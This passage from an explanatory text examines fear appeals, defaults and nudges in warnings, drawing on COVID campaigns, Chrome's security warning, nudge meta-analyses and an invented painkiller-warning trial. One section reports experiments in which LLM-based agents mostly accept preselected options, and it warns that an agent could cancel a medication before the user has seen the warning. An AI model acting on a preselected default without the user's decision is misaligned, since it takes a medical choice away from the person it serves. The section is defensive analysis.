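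Government advertisements that spring warned, "If you go out, you can spread it. People will die." In early 2021 a campaign showed close-ups of patients in oxygen masks and challenged viewers to look the patients in the eyes and say they were following the rules.

Critics, including the journalist Laura Dodsworth in her 2021 book *A State of Fear*, accused the government of frightening the public on purpose and without consent. One of the advisers, the psychologist Gavin Morgan, told Dodsworth that using fear to control people was unethical. A group of psychologists and therapists also complained to the British Psychological Society about covert influence on the public. Several other advisers replied in the BMJ that the government's attempts to frighten people had gone against its scientific advice.

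The wording of the March paper partly supports both sides. The paper recommended emotional messages intended to make people feel more threatened, so the critics' charge has some basis. But it also attached the condition that Witte's model requires, and it was addressed to a government that chose its own advertisements.

A stronger criticism concerns the phrase "personal threat". Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that infection killed about 0.01 per cent of infected 25-year-olds and 15 per cent of infected 85-year-olds. A healthy 25-year-old who felt in little danger of dying was therefore roughly right, and a message that convinced them otherwise would have made their belief less accurate. The better reason for young people to stay at home was that they might infect someone much older. "People will die" at least pointed to the harm to others, and it came with an action that most people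 could take, except those whose jobs required them to go out.

Nobody knows how much the frightening messages changed behaviour, because the whole country saw them while new laws, news reports and rising deaths were also changing it. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* cites a study in which people with a more fearful personality accepted restrictions more readily, but that doesn't show what effect the advertising had.

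### Testing whether the fear fits the danger

These cases suggest three questions to ask about a frightening message. Is the fear in proportion to the probability and severity of the harm? Is it about the right thing? Can the person do something about the harm?

| Message | In proportion? | About the right thing? | Something to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette pack | Probably, since smoking kills up to half of those who never quit | Yes | Yes, but quitting is hard and many smokers need help |
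| Story of a patient who nearly bled to death | Probably not, for 2 extra bleeds per 1,000 people a year | Only if the user connects it with the painkiller | Easy for a sprain, hard for severe arthritis |
| Telling a healthy 25-year-old in 2020 that the virus threatened their own life | No | No, the main danger was to older people | Yes, for most people |

The second question matters for the painkiller warning because the patient in the story took two medicines, and a frightened user might stop the wrong one. The blood thinner is taken to prevent clots and strokes, so stopping it could be far more dangerous than continuing with both. As in the pill scare, the harm would come from a response the warning was not meant to cause. Any frightening version should immediately be followed by "Do not stop your blood thinner without talking to your doctor."

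Proportion is the hardest of the three to judge, because nobody can say how many points of fear a risk of 2 in 1,000 deserves. Designers can still compare warnings. If the painkiller story scored 3 on the scale that Brewer and colleagues used, it would be more frightening than pictures warning about a far deadlier habit, and the designer should tone it down. The comparison needs the same questions and similar readers, since some people are more easily frightened than others. It also assumes that the reference warning arouses about the right amount of fear, which is open to dispute.

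People are especially likely to fear a harm too much when it is vivid and unlikely. In an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of a $20 fine, they would pay $1 and $18. They took the probability into account when they stood to lose money but nearly ignored it when they imagined pain. A vivid story about a bleed could likewise lead people to neglect its probability, even with accurate figures beside it.

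The test can also require more fear. The health assistant that identified early signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting was too calm for the danger. "This can become life-threatening within hours. Call an ambulance now" is frightening, but the harm is likely and severe, and the person can act immediately to address it.

### Numbness to statistics and who may correct it

Defenders of emotional messages argue that plain figures are not neutral either, because people often feel nothing when they read them. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this "psychic numbing". In an experiment published in 2007 by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people could give part of $5 to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one girl, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people, and $1.43 after reading both. If statistics arouse less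 concern than the facts warrant, a story might bring that concern closer to the right level.

The experiment shows that people respond differently to a story and a statistic, but not which response is right. The argument for correction is strongest when the danger is large and the reader already accepts the figures, as with many smokers. It is weaker for the painkiller, where a user who is unmoved by 2 in 1,000 may have understood the number. A designer who claims that users are numb should have evidence beyond their failure to follow the advice. For example, the designer could ask users how bad they think a serious bleed is. If a user pictures a nosebleed, a plain description of a hospital stay with a transfusion would correct that misunderstanding without a near-death story.

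Someone has to decide when people's feelings about a risk need correcting. A developer that gains whenever a user of its assistant stops a risky activity is a poor choice, because every user who carries on will look to it like someone numb to the danger. An elected government has a better claim to decide in an epidemic, where one person's choice endangers others, but it should say openly that it is trying to frighten people and why. When the risk falls mainly on the user, the user has the best claim to decide. An assistant can ask the user's permission, which the people running a public campaign cannot do with each viewer. It can give the figures first and then write, "Would it help if I described what a serious bleed is like?" If the user declines, the plain figures are enough.

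## Setting urgency, prominence and the options offered

After choosing the facts, figures and tone of a warning, a designer still has to decide which button is brightest, how many taps each option takes and whether to mention a deadline. These choices can affect what people do without changing what they know.

### How Google redesigned Chrome's security warning

Browsers interrupt users when they cannot confirm that a connection to a website is private. Sometimes an attacker is trying to read the traffic, but often somebody has merely misconfigured the site or a WiFi log-in page. The user can turn back or carry on. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, describe how Google redesigned Chrome's version of this warning, which most users were ignoring. (SSL is an older name for the technology that protects the connection.)

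Chrome's new warning replaced text about certificates and operating systems with "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The old design gave the two options equal prominence, but the new one made the safe choice a bright blue button and the unsafe choice a grey text link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". In the summer of 2014, Google randomly assigned some users of pre-release versions of Chrome to one of four warnings.

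| Text | Design | Users who turned back | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new text raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and the new design with a grey background added another 26.2. Design accounts for about 96 per cent of the 27.4-point rise. The text's effect could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for that effect runs from about −0.8 to 3.2 points if the cases are independent. Google did not test the old text in the new design, so the experiment does not show whether wording matters more in that design.

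"Design" also covers several changes. Earlier studies found that extra steps alone raised adherence to browser warnings by 2 to 15 per cent, depending on how complicated the steps were. If those figures are percentage points and apply here, at least 11 of the 26 points came from colour and contrast. After Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, adherence rose from 37 to 62 per cent and was still 61 per cent several months later.

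Comprehension hardly improved. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 answers to short surveys that showed the text of different browser warnings in one neutral layout. One question was what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2 per cent chose "A hacker might read your email" over the wrong answer about malware, compared with 37.7 per cent with the old text. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent. With either text, 18 per cent correctly identified what a hacker could see on a bank's website, and most thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. Because the layout never varied, the surveys did not measure how the new design affected understanding.

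### When adherence is an acceptable fallback

Felt and colleagues say they would have preferred users to understand the warning, but they defend getting users to heed it as the alternative "if and when we cannot achieve comprehension". Network attacks are hard to explain in a sentence, and Chrome's users decide within 2.1 seconds in half of cases. Wrongly continuing to a site could expose a bank account or, for a dissident, lead to prison, while someone who turns back from a false alarm usually loses only a visit to one website.

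This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the researchers did not know which warnings reflected real attacks and so could not tell how many of the extra people who turned back were right to do so. They also worried that some users would miss the "Advanced" link and think they had no choice. They could not count these users directly, but they watched Chrome's help pages and saw no complaints from people who could not find the link.

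The defence is much weaker for the painkiller warning. Most users can understand "2 in 1,000 without it, 4 in 1,000 with it", so the assistant does not need to aim for adherence instead. Stopping, the option it calls safe, also has a serious downside for a user with severe arthritis. The assistant can openly recommend stopping while keeping both options visible and equally easy to choose. Bright buttons and hidden links are easier to justify when people cannot learn enough in time and the recommended action has little downside for almost everyone.

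### How much nudges usually change

Few nudges have effects as large as Chrome's. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022), the largest meta-analysis, combined about 450 effects from more than 200 studies. After a correction to the data, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 40 and 60 per cent of people choosing an option. But researchers are more likely to publish successful trials than failed ones, which inflates such averages.

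Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many unsuccessful results are missing.

| Kind of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information, such as simpler or reframed descriptions | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
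| Structure, such as defaults and the effort each option takes | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance, such as reminders and commitments | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11. Their title is stronger than their results, because the evidence on structural nudges was inconclusive and effects varied widely between studies. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but named defaults as an exception.

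Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that these corrections assume the true effects are spread evenly around their average. On that assumption, an average near zero implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot. The objection seems right, so a designer should not use the average to predict the effect of a particular ticked box. The designer also cannot assume that the box will work in the intended direction, because Mertens and colleagues estimated, before correcting for missing studies, that about 15 per cent of nudges would reduce or reverse the behaviour they were meant to encourage.

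Government records avoid the problem of missing studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas in public services. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Their 2020 working paper gives the typical group size as 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government trials.

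The government figure is a better guide to a reworded letter than to a redesigned screen, because most of these nudges were letters or emails and the analysis excluded changes to defaults. Chrome's new design changed what people saw and had to click when deciding. On the scale Mertens and colleagues used, its effect is about 0.6, close to their uncorrected average of 0.62 for defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports similar effects of 0.58 for defaults and 0.67 for added inconvenience, though the second figure comes from only five results. For the painkiller warning, we therefore expect the tick and the extra tap to change more decisions than bold type would.

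### When a deadline is evidence

A deadline is evidence if the danger or the available options change when it passes. For example, doctors can usually give clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, so "go to hospital now" reflects a fact about the treatment. "Decide tonight" in the painkiller warning has no such basis, because neither the danger nor the options change after tonight.

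An assistant can check whether a deadline is justified by comparing the harm a delay would cause with what the user might gain by waiting. The user in the earlier example would give up the painkiller only to avoid at least 5 bleeds per 1,000 people a year. Stopping avoids 2, so it would leave this user worse off by the equivalent of 3 bleeds per 1,000 people a year. Suppose talking to a pharmacist tomorrow has a one in ten chance of preventing that mistake.

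Gain from waiting a day: 1/10 × 3/1,000 ≈ 1 in 3,300

Cost of waiting a day: 2/1,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 1 in 180,000

The gain from waiting is about 55 times the loss. This assumes the mistake would last a year, but even if the user noticed and corrected it after a month, the gain would be more than four times the loss. For someone whose breathing is failing, the loss is greater than the gain, because they have little to learn by waiting and could die overnight.

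Lisa Guo, Jennifer Trueblood and Adele Diederich found in 2017 that gain and loss frames had a larger effect on people who had to choose quickly. A false deadline beside "doubles your risk" might therefore strengthen that phrase's effect, in addition to cutting short a visit to the pharmacist. Auditors count false urgency as a sign of manipulation, but a rule against all urgent language would also block the warnings that people most need.

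Severe weather is a useful test because the urgency is real. Forecasters in several countries have started to describe what a storm will do instead of only giving wind speeds or rainfall. In a New Zealand survey experiment published in 2018, Sally Potter and colleagues found that this made people more concerned and helped them understand the likely effects, but did not significantly change what they said they would do. In a similar experiment on tornado warnings in the United States, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that predictions of more severe damage made people more likely, up to a point, to say they would protect themselves. The predictions also affected whether people planned to shelter at home or leave, and leaving by car can be more dangerous than sheltering when a tornado is minutes away.

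Both experiments measured intentions, and people hearing a real siren may behave differently. The results still suggest that an urgent warning needs a specific instruction as well as a frightening description. "A tornado may reach you in ten minutes. Go to the basement now" gives the reader the danger, the time left and the action to take.

### What over-warning costs

Unnecessary warnings can make people ignore necessary ones. In the hazard alarm example, a single extra false alarm was enough to make a perfectly rational user stop responding altogether. Real people probably lose trust more gradually. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where recent warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.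 This is a correlation, although the study controlled for features of the storms and the places they hit.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) points to a partial remedy. Participants made repeated decisions using forecasts of freezing weather. Too many false alarms reduced their trust and made their decisions worse. Slightly lowering the number of false alarms did not help much, but stating the probability of freezing did. People who know that the chance of freezing is 30 per cent have less reason to feel deceived when it does not freeze.

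Habituation is a separate problem. People can stop noticing a warning they see often, even if it is always correct. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) showed people computer security warnings in a brain scanner and found that visual processing fell sharply the second time they saw a warning. Chrome's redesign seems to have avoided habituation in its first few months, possibly because most users saw the warning no more than once a month. Felt and colleagues also reserved the red background for malware and phishing warnings, which are more often correct, so that false alarms about connections would not damage trust in those warnings.

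Hospital prescribing software alerts doctors throughout the day to allergies, high doses and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined a sample of overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. A low adherence rate may therefore reflect poor alerts rather than careless doctors.

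The number of warnings matters too. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders to primary care clinicians and found that acceptance fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in a visit. If we treat that as an exact rule, n reminders produce n × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ times as many acceptances as one. That is 1.4 times as many for two reminders, 1.47 for three and 1.37 for four. A clinician who receives six would accept about as many as a clinician who receives one, and might ignore the most important. The study was observational and the real pattern will differ, but a developer should count the warnings each user receives as well as judge each one separately.

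Two trials by Brian Strom and colleagues, both published in 2010, tested stronger alerts about blood thinners. In one, doctors who ordered an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin saw either a standard alert or a customised one that they had to respond to. The customised alert made no significant difference, and only about a quarter of alerts in either group led to the desired response.

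The other trial used an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin with a particular antibiotic. The desired response rose from 13.5 to 57.2 per cent, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A developer who measured only adherence would have preferred this alert despite the delays.

### Mortality predictions and nudges for doctors

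A trial in cancer care combined a machine's prediction with several nudges and seems to have avoided some of these problems. Many patients with advanced cancer never talk with their doctor about their prognosis and what they want from treatment. In the trial, Christopher Manz and colleagues (2020) used a machine-learning model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received a weekly email that showed how often they had these conversations compared with their colleagues, and listed up to six high-risk patients due for appointments. They also got a text reminder on the day of an appointment, unless they had opted out.

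The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients, and groups of clinicians started receiving the messages at different, randomly chosen times. Among high-risk patients, the share of visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6 to 15.2 per cent. In a longer follow-up, published in 2023, the share of patients who had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, among those who died, fell from 10.4 to 7.5 per cent. Hospice use and intensive care did not change significantly.

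The clinicians received the prediction, which is evidence, together with the peer comparison, which is presentation, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. It also did not measure whether the clinicians understood the predictions. Even so, this use of nudges is easier to defend than a ticked "Stop the painkiller" box. The messages prompted a conversation in which the patient could still choose any treatment, and the limit of six names a week kept the number of warnings manageable.

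Other nudges towards such conversations have had very mixed results. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* combined 37 studies and found that nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation by about four on average. However, the multiplier expected in a new study ranged from 0.37 to 47, and a value below 1 would mean the nudge made conversations less likely. The review rated none of the randomised trials as having a low risk of bias.

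### When the reader is an AI agent

A person may never see a warning if an AI agent is shopping, booking or managing prescriptions for them. Agents might seem harder to nudge than people because they do not get tired or mind an extra click. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) by sending 3,600 agents, based on six models, to a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories. Some agents found one product already selected, and others saw one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents would have picked the promoted one half the time without a nudge.

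| Nudge | Chose the promoted product, reasoning off | Chose the promoted product, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, more reasoning weakened the effect of the default and strengthened that of the social cue, but models differed widely. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 per cent of the time, down from 84 per cent.

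Halimeh and colleagues treat both results as susceptibility to nudges, but the satisfaction label is also evidence of quality. An agent asked to pick its "preferred" milk has little other information, and other customers' ratings are a sensible guide, so it is unsurprising that an agent that thinks longer relies on them more. Preselection is less informative, although a user who has expressed no preference loses nothing if the agent keeps the preselected product. A harder test would promote a product that was worse on a criterion the user had stated.

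Defaults influence people too. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), people chose an option 51 per cent of the time without a nudge and 88 per cent when it was the default. Most of the older models tested there responded in broadly the same way, though GPT-3.5 Turbo took the default 99 per cent of the time. Social cues may affect people and agents differently, at least in health. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, messages about what other people do had, on average, no effect on health behaviour after correction for publication bias.

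Small changes in wording can alter how strongly a default influences a model. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) describes a game in which seven models each chose how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared pool. The prompt already contained an answer, such as 26, which no sensible strategy recommends. GPT-5.4 gave that answer with a probability of 27 per cent when the prompt called it "pre-selected" and 88 per cent when it called it "pre-filled", although both prompts said that the model could change it.

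On average, defaults had the least effect when the prompt invited the model to choose whatever number it preferred. That wording did not reduce the effect for every model, and the GPT models were tested with reasoning switched off. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that testing a model with one fixed prompt cannot establish how easily defaults sway it. A developer who wants to know how agents will respond to a warning should test several wordings of the warning.

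None of these experiments involved a health or safety warning, and newer models may behave differently. Still, if an agent that manages prescriptions receives the painkiller warning with "Stop the painkiller" already ticked, it might cancel the drug before the user with arthritis has read the warning. Halimeh and colleagues suggest labelling defaults so that software can recognise them, and having agents check important actions against the user's criteria before carrying them out. For a medical decision, the warning should also leave every option unselected and include an instruction for the agent to show the user the figures and wait for an answer. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the agent should try to reach the user and call for help at the same time.

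## Testing whether a warning informs or only steers

A developer who counts only how many users follow a warning cannot tell whether it informed them or merely pushed them. To find out, the developer also has to ask users what they believe, and compare their decisions with those of people who had more information and more time.

### An invented trial of the painkiller warning

Suppose a developer recruits 2,000 people on a blood thinner who have just started the painkiller, and randomly assigns 400 to each of five groups. Four groups each read one version of the warning. The fifth provides the *full-information benchmark*, the choice people make with all the relevant facts, time to think and no pressure. Its members learn both bleeding risks, what a serious bleed involves, how stopping the painkiller might affect their pain and what else they could take for it. They can ask a pharmacist questions,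 and they decide two days later.

Everyone estimates how many of 1,000 people taking both medicines have a serious bleed in a year (the correct answer is 4) and decides whether to stop. All the results are invented.

| Group | Average estimate of the risk, per 1,000 | Share who stop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain figures | 4.5 | 35% |
| "Doubles your risk" | 40 | 50% |
| Patient's story | 5 | 58% |
| "Stop" preselected | 4.5 | 85% |
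| Full information | 4 | 55% |

Readers of the doubling version think the risk is ten times as high as it is. But half of them stop, which is close to the informed group's 55 per cent, so a developer who looked only at decisions might approve that version. Readers of the preselected version know the risk as well as readers of the plain version do, but the share who stop is 30 percentage points higher than in the informed group. The preselected version would pass if developers tested only comprehension, just as counting only adherence would have hidden how little users learned from Chrome's redesigned warning.

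The plain version is accurate but still falls 20 points short of the informed choice. Its readers know the risk, so the shortfall probably comes from facts it leaves out. Some may carry on because they assume the only alternative is a year of pain. The developer should not use the plain version as the neutral standard for judging the others. It should add the missing facts and test that version again before trying anything stronger.

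Comprehension questions can mislead too. A user can know the number without understanding the danger, so the developer should also ask what a serious bleed is and what else could relieve the pain. Asking before the decision may prompt people to think harder than usual, and asking afterwards lets them adjust their answers to justify their choice. The developer can check for both problems by randomizing whether the questions come before or after the decision.

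The developer should look at the whole spread of answers, because a few extreme ones can distort the average. If nine of ten readers answer 4 and the tenth answers 364, the average is 40, even though most of them understood the risk correctly.

### How equal averages can hide the wrong people stopping

The story group's decisions come closest to the informed group's, at 58 per cent against 55. With 400 people in each group, a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. This match in decisions does not by itself show that the story is the best of the four warnings.

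Suppose, however, that half the people in each group have mild aches and half have severe arthritis. The totals could break down like this:

| Out of every 100 people | Stop after full information | Stop after the story |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with mild aches | 48 | 29 |
| 50 with severe arthritis | 7 | 29 |
| All 100 | 55 | 58 |

The story frightens people with mild aches and people with arthritis equally. Of every 100 people, at least 19 with mild aches stay on a drug they would have given up with full information, and at least 22 with arthritis give up one they would have kept. At least 41 therefore make a different decision, although the total who stop taking the drug differs by only 3. From the totals alone, the number who decide differently could be anything from 3 to 87, because nobody is in both the story group and the full-information group.

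The developer can fix this by recording how much pain people have, and how much they value relief from it, before assigning them to groups. The developer can then compare people in different groups who are similar in both respects.

The informed group is also an imperfect standard, because someone has to choose which facts it hears and in what order, and the pharmacist may have strong opinions. One check is to run two informed groups with different pharmacists, one hearing about bleeding first and the other about pain first. If 58 per cent stop in one group and 52 per cent in the other, the benchmark is better treated as a range than a single figure.

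People who drop out are a bigger threat. If 100 of the 400 don't come back after two days, and 55 per cent of the rest stop, the figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 41 to 66 per cent.

### Reversing and combining frames

The developer can run a cheaper test without an informed group by writing the warning in two opposite ways, giving each to a random half of users and comparing their decisions. One half might read that 4 people in 1,000 have a serious bleed and the other that 996 do not. A third group can read both statements, to see whether the complete version makes decisions more alike. To test a preselected option, the developer ticks "Stop" for some users and "Continue" for others. If 85 per cent of the first group stop and 25 per cent of the second do, the tick determined the choice of at least 60 users in every 100.

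The test can miss a fault that both versions share. For example, "this painkiller doubles your risk" can be reframed as "stopping halves your risk", but neither gives the starting risk, so readers of both might stop equally often and be equally wrong. A difference in how readers respond to the two frames also doesn't prove that they made a mistake, since a reader may reasonably take the choice of frame as a sign of what the speaker thinks.

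### Telling people about the technique

Many critics of nudges suspect that nudges work only on people who don't notice them. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that they "work best in the dark". The obvious way to test this is to tell some users about the technique, for instance with the line "We ticked 'Stop' in advance because most people leave a ticked option alone", and see whether the effect disappears.

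In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) combined this test with a reversed default. Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records which treatments someone would want when too ill to say. The form had an answer already ticked for each of five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. The ticks favoured either comfort or prolonging life, chosen at random. Some participants learned about the ticks before filling in the form and others afterwards, and everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

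| When participants chose | Chose comfort when comfort was ticked | Chose comfort when prolonging life was ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing about the ticks | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After hearing about them | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| On the second form, for those who heard about the ticks after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still had an effect after disclosure. On average it did, but when the five treatments were considered separately, the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis. The gap also shrank by about two fifths. Participants who were told about the ticks first were less likely to leave the decision to someone else (about 22 per cent against 28), so the disclosure may have made some of them think harder. The ticks had no effect on a broader question about the overall goal of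 care, where more than three quarters chose comfort whatever the form suggested. People with firm views seem to have been hard to influence.

The disclosure also told participants that another group had the opposite ticks, so they had no reason to take a tick as advice. Users of a health assistant might well take it as advice, which could make the effect larger.

In an experiment published in 2018, Hendrik Bruns and other researchers gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and invited them to spend some of it on cancelling carbon emission permits. Students gave €1.82 on average without a default and €2.95 when a button suggested €8. The average barely changed when the researchers added a note that the suggested amount might influence them (€3.04) or a note that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions (€2.92). Students prone to resent pressure reacted no differently from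 the rest.

These averages look almost identical, but the comparison is not very precise. The published group sizes and spreads give a 95 per cent interval of about −€0.55 to €0.73 for the effect of the first note. The default had added €1.13, so disclosure could have removed nearly half of that increase without the experiment detecting the reduction.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.23). This advantage depended on the method of analysis and the studies included. Two corrections for small-study bias reduced it to just below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40, and it was absent among studies that included a group without any nudge. Of the 117 results, 103 came from defaults, and only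 two studies took place in the field.

### Why an effect that survives disclosure settles little

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, agrees that disclosure rarely weakens a nudge but gives several reasons for caution. The simplest is that many people do not take the disclosure in, so it can hardly change what they do. In several studies, only about half of participants or fewer could identify what they had been told, even with multiple-choice answers. In two experiments, about a third of people noticed an undisclosed default, and disclosing it raised this only to almost 60 per cent.

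The disclosure can also act as a nudge. In most of these studies the researcher designed the choice and often benefited from it, since the default was to answer extra questions without pay. Participants in one study read that by complying they "guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives", which is closer to a plea than a neutral notice. In one experiment that Michaelsen describes, the disclosure had a larger effect than the default it disclosed. The stakes were also usually small, and people may not bother to resist a nudge that costs them a few cents.

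Even when everyone reads and understands a disclosure, the effect can persist for good reasons or bad ones, so its persistence doesn't show whether the warning informs or only steers. Bruns gives the example of an electricity bill with a frowning face for customers who use more than their most efficient neighbours. A customer may know what the face is for and still cut back, because they wanted to know how their use compares. The ticked box gives users no information about bleeding, so those who read the note and leave the box ticked may agree with that choice or may just not bother to change it.

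*Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) argues that people can resist influences they could not notice, contrary to what critics often assume. In its example, Jacob's employer puts unhealthy snacks at eye level to sell more of them. Jacob cares about his fitness, so he looks for something healthier and takes it, without suspecting anything. A user with severe arthritis might untick the pre-ticked box just as easily, while an undecided user might leave it ticked even after reading a full explanation of defaults. Knowing about an influence is therefore separate from being able to resist it, and a disclosure changes only what the user knows.

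The test can also err in the other direction. If users learn that the assistant chose the patient's story to make an impression, some may keep taking the painkiller out of irritation. The story would then lose its effect, but that would not prove it had misled anyone.

### Asking again after a delay

Another test is to contact all the users a week later, show them the plain figures with no option preselected, and let them choose again. This test suits the deadline version especially well, because a user who was rushed into stopping tonight may think differently after talking to a pharmacist. If many users who saw the deadline reverse their decision and few who saw the plain version do, the deadline probably made them decide before they had thought it through.

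A decision that lasts is harder to interpret. On the second form in the study by Loewenstein and colleagues, nothing was ticked and participants had to answer afresh, but the original ticks still produced a gap of 11 points. The researchers could not tell whether the first form had changed how participants thought about the treatments, or whether participants were saving effort or trying to look consistent. They also gave participants the second form immediately after the first.

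After a long delay, some people will not reply, and others will have had a bad week of pain or forgotten why they were worried. The follow-up should therefore repeat the comprehension questions. If a user goes back to the painkiller but now puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, the change of mind is not evidence that the original warning was too strong.

### Tracing the effect with mediation analysis

Mediation analysis is meant to estimate how much of a warning's effect passes through a particular belief or feeling. The developer randomly assigns readers a version of the warning, measures their beliefs and fear after they read it, and calculates how much each version changes the share who stop. The developer then repeats the calculation among people with the same level of fear. If the story's effect mostly vanishes, the developer attributes it to fear.

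A conference poster by Chew (2023) applies the method to disclosed defaults in advance care planning, with 343 participants. People told about a default that went against their preference were more interested in learning how to record their wishes than people with no default. The estimated effect was 0.58 on the poster's scale. It fell to 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once the analysis accounted for how much they resented the threat to their freedom.

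The experiment is weaker because it randomly assigns the version of the warning but not how much fear readers feel. Someone who has already decided to stop may report more fear to justify the decision, and the analysis would count that fear as a cause. The painkiller trial can avoid this by changing the suspected cause directly. To test whether "doubles your risk" works through a false belief about the starting risk, the developer can add "from 2 to 4 in 1,000" for a random half of its readers. If fewer of them stop, leaving out those numbers had led some readers to stop.

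Tracing an effect to fear would not condemn the warning either. The developer would still have to ask whether the fear fitted the danger.

### The publicity principle

Experiments can show how a warning affects people, but not whether a developer may use it. To answer that question, Thaler and Sunstein borrow the publicity principle from the political philosopher John Rawls. As De Marco and Douglas report it, the principle forbids a government to adopt any policy that it could not, or would not, justify openly to the people it governs. In 2021 Thaler and Sunstein added that officials should be happy to reveal their methods and motives.

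A developer can apply the principle by writing down its defence of the warning's design. For the preselected version, the defence might read, "We tick 'Stop' because 85 per cent of users then stop, compared with 55 per cent of those who have all the facts and time to think." A developer who would be embarrassed to publish that sentence has a reason to remove the tick.

The principle requires only that the developer be able to defend the nudge. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch consider this too weak, and argue that a government should actually tell people how it is trying to shape their choices, even if the nudge then works less well. De Marco and Douglas add that being willing to defend a nudge does not help people notice that they are exposed to it. A developer could keep a good defence of the tick on file without showing it to any user.

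An older version of the test comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not be made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for an action to be right. In Kant's own examples, a policy fails if making it public would defeat its purpose. The entry points out that a ruler with overwhelming power could announce almost any policy and still pass. Defaults raise a similar difficulty because they usually keep working after disclosure. A developer loses little by admitting to them, and the admission alone proves very little. The written defence therefore has to persuade the users it is addressed to.

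### Surveys of which nudges people accept

Opinion surveys give some evidence of what would persuade users. In an American survey described in Research Live's *BE bites*, 80 per cent of people approved of automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans and 74 per cent approved of compulsory graphic warnings on cigarette packs. But 73 per cent disapproved of a default that would donate $50 from a person's tax return to the Red Cross unless they opted out. Sunstein concludes from such surveys that people stop supporting a nudge when they suspect the motives behind it, or fear that inertia could leave them with outcomes against their interests or values. If a developer gains whenever users stop, a "Stop" box that it has already ticked could easily provoke both objections.

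Opinion on nudging varies between countries. Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, found strong majority support in seven of the eight countries surveyed, including Brazil, China and South Africa. Japan was the exception. Their *Behavioral Insights All Over the World?* suggests that approval may be related to trust. A developer with users in many countries should not assume that one country's answers hold in the others.

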